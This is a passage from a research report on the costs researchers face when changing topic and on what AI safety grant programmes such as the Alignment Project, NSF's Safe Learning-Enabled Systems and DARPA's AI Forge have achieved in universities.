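| Cited it more than once | 18,505 | +0.037 | −0.7 percentage points |

Researchers who had relied more heavily on the retracted paper moved further from their earlier topics than those who had relied on it less, and their impact fell more. This is the strongest causal evidence in the study, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Concluding that the move itself reduced their impact also requires assuming that the retraction did not reduce it in any other way.

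That assumption is doubtful. If the whole fall in hit rate came from pivoting, a pivot from 0 to 1 would lower the hit rate by about 19 percentage points for researchers who had cited the retracted paper more than once. That is more than four times the estimate from comparing a researcher's own papers. The gap could mean that forced moves are worse than voluntary ones, which seems plausible because people who choose to move can wait for a good opportunity. But a retraction may also cast doubt on researchers' related findings or leave them with useless data.

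A smaller test in psychology has the same problem. In 2015, a large project tried to reproduce 100 psychology studies and failed with 64. Hill and colleagues identified 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies. Their average pivot rose by 0.014 and their chance of a hit fell by 1.5 percentage points. If pivoting caused all of that fall, a full pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, but it is also a reason not to treat the retraction results as a clean measure of the harm from changing topic.

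### When COVID-19 drew researchers in

COVID-19 attracted researchers to a new topic instead of driving them from an old one, which makes it a closer parallel to a newly recognised safety problem. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on the disease from 2020 alone. The pandemic affected all of science at once, which left no unaffected group for a natural experiment, so they compared scientists who wrote about COVID-19 with similar scientists who did not, and COVID-19 papers with other papers the same people published that year. They measured a paper's success by how often earlier papers in the same journal had become hits, because recent papers had had little time to collect citations.

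COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers with the same pivot size. Their authors had typically moved much further from their previous work, however, and the papers with larger pivots generally appeared in weaker journals. For the average COVID-19 paper:

net advantage = premium for the topic − penalty for the larger pivot.

In the data, large pivots cancelled most of the premium for working on COVID-19. To illustrate with invented numbers, if working on COVID-19 added 3 percentage points and the extra distance subtracted 2, the average author would gain only 1. Virologists who already studied coronaviruses could get nearly all of the premium, while people from distant fields gained little or did worse than if they had stayed in their own field.

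The penalty was less widespread in COVID-19 research. Larger pivots were associated with publication in weaker journals in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some of these fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so chance may explain part of the difference. Journals may also be more willing to publish outsiders when a problem is urgent and has few established experts.

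In more than 80% of fields, researchers who published on COVID-19 were further into their careers than other authors and had a stronger citation record, so they were not mainly beginners with little to lose. They worked in teams about 28% larger than usual and took on unusually many new co-authors. COVID-19 papers were also less likely to acknowledge a grant than other papers with similar pivots. That may be because researchers could write the first papers faster than funders could award new grants, but it shows that many scientists will change topic without a dedicated grant when a problem is prominent enough. Few other safety problems will ever be as prominent as COVID-19 was in 2020.

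### Changing field before a career begins

If expertise and reputation make it hard to change topic, people with little of either should find it easy. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. About 38.5% of applicants applied in a different subject from their previous degree. The researchers measured the distance between the two subjects using published estimates of how much the wording of their research abstracts differs.

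Even at this stage, an applicant changing subject by an average distance was 5.3% less likely to receive an offer than a similar applicant staying in the same subject. That was a drop of 0.8 percentage points from an overall acceptance rate of 15%, about the same as for an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. The comparison takes account of grades, test scores, research experience, demographics and the programme's competitiveness that year, but the data leave out much of what an admissions committee sees, such as how convincing an applicant's stated reasons for moving were.

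A recommender who publishes in the target field may remove most of the penalty for moving. An average move lowered the chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points for applicants without such a recommender, and by an estimated 0.3 points, or 74% less, for applicants with one. This difference was statistically significant on the two alternative measures of distance but not on the main one. It may also not be due to the letter itself. Applicants usually get such a recommender by working with somebody in the new field, so they are likely to have more relevant experience and a firmer commitment to moving. A programme that gives outsiders a research placement in AI safety could help under either explanation, since a placement can provide both the experience and the letter.

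Students who changed subject also took longer to finish. At any given point, an enrolled student who had made an average-sized change of subject was 10.7% less likely to graduate than a comparable student who had not changed. The two groups had similar numbers of papers and citations, and those who had changed subject were no more likely to have an exceptional publication or citation record. These results cover only people the university admitted and who chose to come, so they leave out weaker candidates from distant subjects. Even so, the penalty for students already in a programme, mostly lost time, seems modest beside the pivot penalty for established researchers.

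The measure of distance can give odd results. Among the applicants it counted as having moved furthest, the most common move was from physics to astronomy, which few physicists would consider a big change. The study also covers only one university, whose committees may be more or less open to outsiders than those elsewhere.

### What funders pay to redirect scientists

Enough money could make up for these losses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much it takes, using grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. Most NIH competitions are open to any suitable topic, but the agency also issues "requests for applications", which set aside money for particular topics. Myers used data on which scientists applied to which calls to work out how they weighed funding against staying close to their existing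 work.

The method starts with an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. The algorithm scores how similar the text of each call is to the abstracts of a scientist's earlier publications, based on the terms they share. All else being equal, a shared term that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, so two texts that both mention an unusual virus score far higher than two that both mention cells.

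Myers then modelled the decision to apply. A scientist's expected gain from entering competition is

V = W(s, p, n) − C(s),

where W is the expected reward, C is the cost of entering, s is the similarity between the call and the scientist's past work, p is the money available and n is the expected number of competitors. In this simplified version, other features of the call and the scientist are left out. Including competitors is important because generous calls attract more rivals. An analysis that ignored them could mistake a crowded competition for a lack of interest in money.

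Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but the similarity of a scientist's existing work to the call had a much stronger effect. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the results, reports that being in the top 1% of scientists for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore draws mainly on the small group of scientists who already do very similar work.

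Getting other researchers to change topic takes a lot of money. In the online appendix to the published paper, Myers estimates that a typical scientist would be equally happy with an average next project that came with four times the expected NIH funding, or with a project one standard deviation closer to their past work and no extra funding. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a one-in-five chance of a $500,000 grant is worth $100,000. A fourfold increase could mean a $2 million grant at the same odds, or an $800,000 grant with a one-in-two chance.

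The abstract of the 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), also equated the fourfold increase with an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract contains no dollar figure, only the statement that a small change of direction requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation". The ratio is safer to use than the dollar figure. It is also easier to apply outside biomedicine, because biomedical laboratories have unusual costs and a single piece of their equipment often costs more than $100,000.

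One standard deviation is not a large change. Myers illustrates it with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Projects within one standard deviation of the average next project include testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys, vaccinating monkeys against a relative of HIV, and developing a way to monitor genetic changes in such viruses. For an economist who has studied economies of scale in drug research, the projects in that range are all still about drug companies. If each further standard deviation also required four times as much money, moving two would take sixteen times as much. The estimate does not establish that the pattern continues that far, but it gives little reason to expect that a grant of ordinary size would move a virologist into economics.

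The choice of topics for the calls may have made scientists seem somewhat more reluctant to change topic than they are. NIH staff told Myers that they often use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which tend to be subjects that scientists have avoided. But Congress also influences which topics get calls by asking for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patient groups, and these diseases may be more attractive to study. Myers compares calls within similar areas of science to reduce these biases, but the topics were not chosen at random.

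Myers estimates that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. This is an effect of who applied, not evidence that changing direction made anyone more productive. In the 2018 draft, directed and undirected research looked about equal in costs and benefits. According to a summary of that draft by the American Council on Science and Health, targeted grants raised publications by 16–24%, but many recipients returned to their main interests once the money ended. If that is right, counting papers during a grant would overstate how many researchers a funder had permanently moved to a new topic.

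These results fit with Hill and colleagues' finding that grants mostly accompany small pivots. Funders prefer applicants with relevant experience, and applicants prefer calls close to their experience. A funder can increase work on a topic with grants, but because of these preferences the new work will come largely from researchers already working on related topics.

### Moving to escape a loss of funding

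Researchers may respond differently if staying on their topic could lose them money. In 2018, the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that brought scrutiny to scientists with Chinese connections. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with colleagues in China between 2009 and 2013. It matched 6,926 of them with 13,685 scientists whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries, and compared the two groups before and after 2019.

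The scientists with Chinese collaborators later received 17.5% less US federal funding a year than the comparison group. They also pivoted more, as measured by the same reference-based method that Hill and colleagues used. Many began pivoting before they received any new grant, so they were not just doing what a new funder had paid for. Others left research altogether. By the end of 2021, 92% of the affected group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the comparison group.

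Affected scientists who changed topic received about as much federal money as comparison scientists who also changed topic, while affected scientists who kept their old topics received less than comparison scientists who kept theirs. The fall in affected scientists' funding relative to the comparison group is reasonably good evidence of a causal effect. The evidence that changing topic helped is weaker, because scientists chose whether to change, and those with the strongest prospects may have found it easiest.

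The benefit of pivoting was also uneven. In politically sensitive fields, including nanotechnology and high-energy physics, scientists who pivoted lost even more funding. Pivoting offered no clear protection to scientists of Asian descent. Junior scientists seemed more willing than senior ones to change topic, but only senior scientists lost less funding by doing so. Li and colleagues also found the usual fall in citations among scientists who changed topic. Funding cuts can therefore make researchers leave a topic, but they may hurt early-career researchers most, and they give a funder little control over which topics researchers move to.

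### What this implies for entering AI safety

None of these studies measured the cost of entering AI safety, so applying them to it is an inference. Their most useful prediction is that the cost rises with the distance between a researcher's current work and the new topic. Machine-learning researchers should be able to enter the parts of AI safety closest to their own work at modest cost, while an economist who wants to do technical work on AI models would face a much larger one.

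A penalty based on journals is a poor guide for machine-learning researchers, because databases often treat each year's conference proceedings as a separate journal. If a researcher's earlier papers cited work from NeurIPS 2017 and 2018, and a new paper on the same problem cites work from NeurIPS 2020, the pivot size on those references alone would be 1, even though the researcher has not changed topic. Papers that cite the latest conference work may also attract more citations, which would hide any real penalty. Hill and colleagues suggest that this may be why larger pivots go with slightly higher impact in three small areas of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. The larger areas of computer science show the usual penalty, but its exact size there is very uncertain.

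The content of the work is a better guide to how hard a switch will be. A specialist in adversarial robustness who starts attacking language models can keep most of their methods and submit to the same conferences. Someone who studies how neural networks learn can move into interpretability without winning over an unfamiliar community. The subjects with the most AI safety papers at the main conferences are interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming, which all closely resemble work in ordinary machine learning. Control has no obvious counterpart there, and it has hardly any papers. This is only a correlation, and control is also a newer subject.

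Changing topic may also be rewarded more in machine learning than in other fields. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* followed more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine-learning venues in the decade before 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet set off the shift to deep learning. Scientists who persisted with their earlier research published more papers but received fewer citations. Most scientists kept a moderate overlap with their past work, although impact continued to rise for those who moved further from it. Scientists who were already successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly.

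A machine-learning researcher entering AI safety today might therefore publish less for a while but gain more citations per paper. That depends on whether the field's rewards are moving towards safety. Deep learning took over the leading conferences, but safety still makes up a small share of their papers. If AI safety becomes a permanent specialty of moderate size, as it could, the ordinary pivot penalty would be a better guide to the researcher's prospects than the history of deep learning.

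How hard it is for an economist to move into AI safety depends on what they plan to do. Running experiments on AI models would mean learning a new technical literature and writing for conferences that few economists follow. On Hill and colleagues' scale, that would probably be a pivot close to 1. Working with computer scientists would help supply the missing skills, and larger teams with new co-authors tend to have more impact, but the pivot penalty persists in those teams too. An economist could instead study how competition affects AI companies' spending on safety, and cite mostly economics journals. That would be a much smaller pivot, although AI safety researchers might be less likely to read the result.

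The same reasoning applies to funders, including AI safety grant programmes. A grant of ordinary size may be enough for a machine-learning researcher whose work is already close to a safety problem. Drawing an economist into technical research could take several times as much, if Myers's ratio applies here at all. A broader call for proposals would let more researchers apply without changing topic much. After the 2016–17 Zika outbreak, the NIH sought a vaccine through a call that also covered many other dangerous pathogens. A call for research on AI developers' incentives, for example, could attract economists for less money than one that asked them to become machine-learning researchers. For technical subjects far from researchers' current work, it may be cheaper to support students who have not yet specialised, especially if they can work with someone in the field before applying for a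 doctorate.

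## What have grants for AI safety achieved in universities?

AI safety grants have supported well over a hundred research teams, many of them at universities. Most of the academics who can be identified already worked on topics close to those the funders named, as Myers's results from biomedicine would predict. No funder appears to have compared its grantees with the applicants it turned down, so nobody knows how many academics entered AI safety because of a grant.

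### The first philanthropic grants

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, ran the first large grant competition for AI safety in 2015. It received nearly 300 applications and divided about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, among 37 projects. The grants averaged about $190,000, and some went to researchers in law, economics and ethics. Four years later the main machine-learning conferences accepted only 9 AI safety papers, so the programme did not quickly draw large numbers of researchers into the field, though some grantees published elsewhere.

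Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, became the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. From 2018 it funded fellowships for doctoral students in machine learning. In 2021 it invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems. It lists 23 recipients, who shared $15.7 million, an average of about $680,000 each. All but one worked at academic institutions.

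Twenty of the 23 recipients worked on interpretability, human feedback or making AI systems truthful, which are close to ordinary machine-learning research. Only two received money for measuring and forecasting risks. Researchers may have preferred to propose familiar work, or Open Philanthropy may have thought the familiar proposals were better. The recipients differed in how new they were to the subject. Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and David Krueger at Cambridge had already published on alignment, while David Blei at Columbia was best known for statistical methods that find themes in large collections of text.

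These were large sums for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a broader call for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on it.

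### The National Science Foundation's programme

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major public funder of computer science at American universities. In February 2023 it opened a grant competition with Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals, budgeted $20 million over two years for about nine projects a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the planned $20 million.

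NSF wanted to build a community of researchers who could give rigorous evidence that a system containing machine learning was safe. Applicants had to define what safety meant for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold and explain how they would test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the required sections. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system more accurate. It excluded research on defending systems against attackers too, which left out much of adversarial robustness, the largest AI safety subject at the main conferences in the previous three years.

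In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects involving 15 institutions. Most projects concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other machines that act automatically. A Harvard team proposed mathematical guarantees for generative AI, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to check the safety of AI systems that generate sequences. The University of Wisconsin–Madison received money to detect data unlike any in a system's training set.

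Control engineers had studied how to guarantee the safety of machines long before 2023, so many of these teams probably didn't have to change their research much. Their work could still be useful, since self-driving cars need safety guarantees too. But the programme shows how much a call's definition of safety affects who benefits from it. A count of AI safety papers that covers only advanced AI and misalignment would exclude most of the work these 11 teams planned.

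NSF has since archived the call, which had only two deadlines, the second in January 2024. A professor who spent a year after the first awards preparing to enter the field would have had no round left to apply to.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, made the most deliberate attempt to recruit researchers from outside the field. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included governments, philanthropies and AI companies. In the funding call, *The Alignment Project*, the institute welcomed researchers who were only beginning to explore the subject and said that solving the problem would take people who "may have never considered this topic before".

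The UK AI Security Institute also divided its research questions by academic discipline, and its *Our priority research areas* advised readers to go directly to their own field. This should make it easier for researchers to move into AI safety, because an economist, for example, can find a relevant problem without first reading the machine-learning literature. It may also attract proposals that apply an old method to AI without addressing an important safety problem, giving reviewers more to screen.

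The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, published in February 2026, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed every proposal, shortlisted 101, and helped those teams improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, which was at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of the shortlist. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

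The winners work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. They include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. Their project examines how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences, and how designers might influence its behaviour by choosing what it remembers or forgets. Eva Silverstein, a physicist, and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, will study a way to make the results of AI training more predictable. Two other projects involve Stanford professors of management science, statistics and electrical engineering. In one, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

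By the time of the awards, new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute said applications for the next round would open in the summer, but that round did not take place as planned. By mid-August 2026, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

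The institute gave no reason for the change, but the money may have run out. In February it described the £27 million as the total available, and by August it reported on its website that the first round had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. If the money had run out, a second round would have needed new contributions. First-round grants averaged about £450,000, within the permitted range of £50,000 to £1 million.

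### AI Forge

In June 2026 NSF and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, launched AI Forge, a programme of university-led research for national security. Its initial subjects are interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. NSF describes 15 research challenges in these subjects, developed from discussions with AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA and NSF planned to revise the challenges every six months.

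DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities, described projects lasting up to a year and worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. DARPA expected to make several awards a year. The first competition capped awards at $1.5 million, according to the programme's website, AI Forge. Teams submit a five-page abstract, and a governing council invites some of them to present their plans at a "Pitch Day" before selecting the winners. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project.

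DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, and in late August the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. A later version, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, described a second round of challenges and a fourth subject, AI assurance, which concerns how people can justify continued trust in a system. It gave 23 October as the publication date for the next schedule and mentioned no awards.

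The number of institutions, 129, does not measure how many groups of researchers have taken up AI safety. DARPA accepted one response per university, required a senior administrator to authorise it and refused responses from individual professors. A university could therefore join based on work its staff were already doing. In the competition, each university may submit only one abstract per round, so a large department may have to choose between several teams. A newcomer would probably struggle to be chosen over an established specialist.

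The short projects also favour people who can start immediately. A one-year grant can pay an experienced postdoctoral researcher, but it covers only a small part of a doctorate. NSF's earlier grants could last three or four years, so they were better suited to training someone in a new subject.

### Other grants and the sums involved

The UK AI Security Institute has also run two smaller schemes. It gave 20 teams seed grants to study risks to infrastructure and society, each worth up to £200,000 according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. Its Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, offers academics and non-profit organisations between £50,000 and £200,000.

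AI companies have also paid for outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the AI Safety Fund together with several philanthropies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in grants. Schmidt Sciences, another of the fund's supporters, runs its own programme. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* features 47 projects and argues that companies have weak incentives to fund basic safety research and that the field makes too little use of academics.

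| Programme | Total money | Awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $7 million | 37 | $190,000 |
| Open Philanthropy's deep learning call | $15.7 million | 23 | $680,000 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first awards | $10.9 million | 11 | $990,000 |
| UK systemic safety grants | At most £4 million | 20 | At most £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | About £27 million | 60 | £450,000 |
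| AI Safety Fund, 11 grantees | More than $5 million | 11 | More than $450,000 |

The amounts include some funding outside universities, such as an Alignment Project grant to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They also leave out larger programmes with a wider purpose, like the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

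### Newcomers, specialists and relabelling

A grant can bring a researcher into AI safety, let someone already in the field do more of the same work, or pay for work the researcher has merely redescribed to fit the call for proposals. Funders cannot easily tell these cases apart, because applicants know far more than funders do about what would happen without the money.

NSF tried to exclude work with a weak connection to its call by ruling out projects that improve safety only as a by-product of better performance. The UK's Challenge Fund goes further by asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (UK AI Security Institute, *Grants*). But every applicant has a reason to claim this, and reviewers usually have no way to check.

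The Stanford project on training shows why it is hard to tell from the outside whether a grant has changed what researchers study. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The new project will test it on larger models and examine whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. Researchers might well have wanted to do that without the grant. However, the team will also study whether more predictable training makes it possible to steer a model away from misaligned behaviour, and they may have included that question because of the grant.

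Ganguli was also not new to funded safety research, having already received money for interpretability through Open Philanthropy's earlier call. That doesn't make the second grant wasteful, since a specialist can use money well, but it would be wrong to count the Alignment Project's 60 awards as 60 entries into the field.

Bergemann and Morris look more like genuine entrants. They use familiar methods, but the problem of how to design an AI system's memory differs from anything that arises in markets with only human participants. They also seem to have entered with relatively little effort, because they chose a question that suits their existing tools and did not have to become machine-learning engineers.

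Van Roy's case falls in between. The planned model of catastrophic misalignment is plainly safety research, but Van Roy had already worked for years on reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI systems through rewards. A reader who saw only "management science" in the announcement could easily overestimate how far outside AI the grant had reached. A researcher's department is a poor guide to their expertise, especially in subjects where mathematicians, engineers and statisticians use similar methods.

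Project titles are not much better. Schmidt Sciences' list includes a study of whether large reasoning models behave differently when observed, which is clearly a safety concern. It also includes "Formal Verification of Software", a subject computer scientists have studied for decades. This project may well apply that work to an important AI risk, but its title could belong to an ordinary computer science grant.

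A broad definition can also make uptake look greater than it is. The LessWrong analysis of conference papers defines AI control as limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its operators, and only nine papers met that definition. DARPA's *AI Forge* defines control more broadly, as techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. One of its challenges, on containing agents that may not be trustworthy, fits the narrower definition, but others cover steering models and recording where their components came from. If AI Forge funds 20 papers labelled as control research, far fewer could be about the narrower problem.

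A better test of relabelling would follow teams whose proposals were rejected. If they published nearly the same work within a few years but no longer called it safety research, that would suggest the call had mainly changed how they described their work. If they abandoned the projects, the money probably mattered. If they did the work anyway and still presented it as safety research, they did not need the grant, though writing the proposal may have introduced them to the problem. The funders hold the proposals, so they could run this test or give researchers confidential access.

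### What applications and acknowledgements prove

The Alignment Project's 800 applications are good evidence that many researchers were willing to propose alignment research when someone offered to fund it. They are stronger evidence of this than earlier surveys of scientists' opinions, because writing even a short proposal takes effort. Neither the number of applications nor the count of 466 institutions shows how many applicants were new to the subject. A university with a large safety group counts as one institution, as does a university with a single interested professor.

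The number of applications also depends on how much funding applicants could expect. Dividing £27 million by 800 gives at most about £34,000 in expected funding per application. Researchers already close to alignment might find that worthwhile, as they could reuse ideas and had a better chance of winning. The expected reward was small for researchers who would need a year to learn the subject, unless the research itself appealed to them. The number of applications is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers from more distant fields a larger or more reliable fund could attract.

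The 41 teams that were shortlisted but not funded would be the best available comparison group. Suppose that three years later, 42 of the 60 funded teams and 20 of the 41 unfunded teams had published on alignment. The estimated effect would be 21 percentage points (70% versus 49%), or about 13 extra teams. But with so few teams, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 40 points. Such a study could probably detect a large effect, but would leave its size very uncertain.

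The estimate could also be biased in either direction. Reviewers presumably chose teams that were more likely to produce good alignment research, which would make the grants look more effective than they were. But unsuccessful teams also received advice from the institute and could take improved proposals to other funders, so comparing the two groups would miss any effect of that help. Adding the roughly 700 applicants who were not shortlisted would provide more data, but they probably differed much more from the winners.

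An acknowledgement in a paper shows that a grant helped support the work, but not that it changed the topic. Professors often combine several sources of money, and they may thank a funder for a student's salary even if the student would have studied the same problem while funded by a teaching post. The count of 120 safety papers that credit Open Philanthropy therefore measures its involvement, and may include papers that would have been written without its grants.

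The same count may understate Open Philanthropy's contribution. Because NSF distributed the foundation's $5 million alongside its own money, researchers with a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant may thank only NSF.

### Did early grants start the later growth?

The best argument for the grants is that they supported the few people who worked on AI safety before it was popular. More than half of the few safety papers at the main conferences in 2019 were connected to known backers. Those early researchers defined problems, trained students and published work that later researchers could cite. If many academics were waiting for others to start first, as the theoretical models suggest, a small amount of early funding could have had a large effect.

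One career shows how a grant might indirectly bring later researchers into AI safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, received one of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants. Hadfield-Menell, then Russell's doctoral student, published on how machines could learn what people want, and later became a professor at MIT and received money from Open Philanthropy's call. Hadfield-Menell's own students can now enter AI safety without any contact with the original funder, and a search of their acknowledgements would not find the 2015 grant.

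The grant does not deserve all the credit, however. Russell was already arguing publicly that AI researchers should work on safety before he received it, and he could probably have found other money for a promising student. The example shows how early grants could plausibly lead to later papers, but we cannot tell from one successful student how many other grants achieved nothing.

One argument against crediting grants with the growth in AI safety papers is that papers without known backing account for about 85% of it between 2019 and 2026. Most of the large grants came too late or funded the wrong subjects to explain the rest. ICLR and ICML had closed submissions for 2026 before the Alignment Project announced its awards, so those grants could not have paid for the conference papers, though preparing proposals in 2025 may have led a few teams to start work early. AI Forge had not announced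 any projects by late August. NSF's first 11 teams started in time, but most were working on machines and control systems that fall outside the narrow definition of AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's earlier call is a more plausible cause. It funded established academics shortly before safety papers began to multiply, and interpretability, one of its main directions, became the largest safety subject at the conferences. But interpretability was already attracting researchers when the foundation chose it, and the 23 recipients could not have written most of the 657 papers on it. Any large effect must have come through people who read the recipients' work, studied with them or saw that respected academics were taking the subject seriously.

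Researchers could test for such an effect by checking whether unbacked authors had studied or written papers with earlier grantees, and whether unbacked papers relied heavily on ideas from backed ones. They could then compare those links with links in a similar area of machine learning that had no dedicated philanthropic funding. Citations alone would not settle the question, because authors often cite well-known papers that did not influence their choice of topic. But finding few connections would count strongly against the idea that the early grants started the later growth.

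On present evidence, grants probably mattered a good deal to the small field that existed before 2020, and much less as a direct source of papers after 2023. Early grants may have had large indirect effects, but the surge in papers might also have happened without them, only a little later.

### Changing political support

Public funding for AI safety has depended on how governments want to define the subject at the time. NSF's 2023 programme emphasised dependable systems in settings such as healthcare, transport and finance. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both governments remained interested in alignment after these changes. In July 2025 the White House called for research on interpretability, control and robustness in its AI Action Plan, and the British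 government launched the Alignment Project a week later.

The British government presented alignment as a way both to protect against serious risks and to remove an obstacle to AI adoption. AI Forge relies much more on military arguments. Its report says that companies neglect some national-security problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial reward, and it presents secure and reliable AI as a foundation for American dominance. DARPA's launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), includes among the program's goals systems that their operators can understand and that remain secure in contested environments.

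These arguments may make funding for safety easier to defend politically. They have also won some support among people who care about alignment for other reasons. The programme manager's letter to universities appeared on LessWrong as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, with an introduction that welcomed the prospect of alignment research being used in government and the military. A researcher who wants to study how to contain an untrustworthy AI agent can apply to AI Forge without sharing its military aims, if the work fits one of its challenges. Safety specialists can therefore relabel their work too, by describing existing plans in the language of defence.

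The military framing also limits recruitment. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead AI Forge projects, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. These rules matter because many doctoral students in American computer science come from abroad. DARPA asked universities about their defence partnerships and ability to handle classified work, although it describes the projects as fundamental research and prefers open-source licences. Some academics will object to military funding on principle, but no published figures show how many AI safety researchers it has deterred or attracted.

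The names continue to change. NSF now calls its AI page *Super Intelligence*, the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has "Super Intelligence" in its name. New names need not change the research, but frequent changes to the programmes themselves are a bigger problem for researchers deciding whether to spend several years on a safety problem. NSF excluded research on adversaries in 2023 and made it one of three priorities in 2026, while Britain promised a second alignment competition and then shelved it. Academics with secure posts and other grants can wait for the next call, but a new assistant professor may need the money before a tenure decision.

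## Do prizes, eminent scientists and respected venues draw researchers in?

A new topic can attract researchers without new funding if they expect the work to bring them recognition. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared 11,539 topics associated with a prize with similar topics that had none. Ten years after the prize, 37% more scientists a year were entering the prizewinning topics than the comparison topics. This is the largest study of its kind, but its design cannot show that the prizes caused the growth.

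### How topics grow after a prize

Jin and colleagues collected data on 405 scientific prizes, including the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. These prizes were awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. Since prizes usually go to people rather than topics, the researchers had to infer which topics each award honoured. They counted every topic on which the winner had published before the award and had at least ten papers in total. This gave about four topics per award, some of which probably had little to do with the prize.

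They then matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline. In each of the previous ten years, the matched topics had grown at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the prizewinning topic on all six measures below. Star scientists are the 5% most cited in their discipline.

| Yearly measure | Prizewinning topics compared with matched topics, ten years after the prize |
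|---|---|
| Papers | 40% more |
| Citations | 33% more |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% more |
| Scientists continuing to work on the topic | 55% more |
| Scientists publishing on it for the first time | 37% more |
| Star scientists working on it | 47% more |

The gap between prizewinning topics and their matched topics opened in the year after the prize and kept widening. The rise in new entrants averaged about 23% over the decade. Nearly half of the entrants were publishing their first paper, which fits the idea that topics gain people most easily through students. But only 60% of prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics.

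Topics grew most after prizes for recent research. When the winner had started on the topic one standard deviation more recently, the topic's advantage in attracting new entrants was about 14% larger. Discipline-specific prizes were associated with 5.3% more citation growth than general science prizes, and prizes with money with only 1.9% more than prizes without. These comparisons control for the prize's age and visibility and for whether the winner was already a star.

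Funding did not explain the growth. Jin and colleagues could trace NIH grants for biomedical research for 2,853 of the topics. Before the prize, the prizewinning topics received the same NIH funding as their matches or slightly less, and their funding stayed flat afterwards. They still grew faster, even when the researchers compared them only with other NIH-funded topics.

The study shows that topics can grow after a prize without extra NIH money, but not what would have happened if their funding had risen. It also leaves out other funders and most fields outside biomedicine. It therefore does not support Uzzi's claim, in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, that prizes have the effect on science that people usually credit to money.

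### Do prizes cause growth or anticipate it?

The experts on prize committees may recognise a promising topic before its promise shows in publication counts. Suppose two topics have grown at the same rate for ten years, and a researcher in one of them has just invented a much better instrument. The committee honours the inventor, and the topic takes off, as it would have without the prize. A study that matched the two topics on past growth would still wrongly credit the prize for the difference between them.

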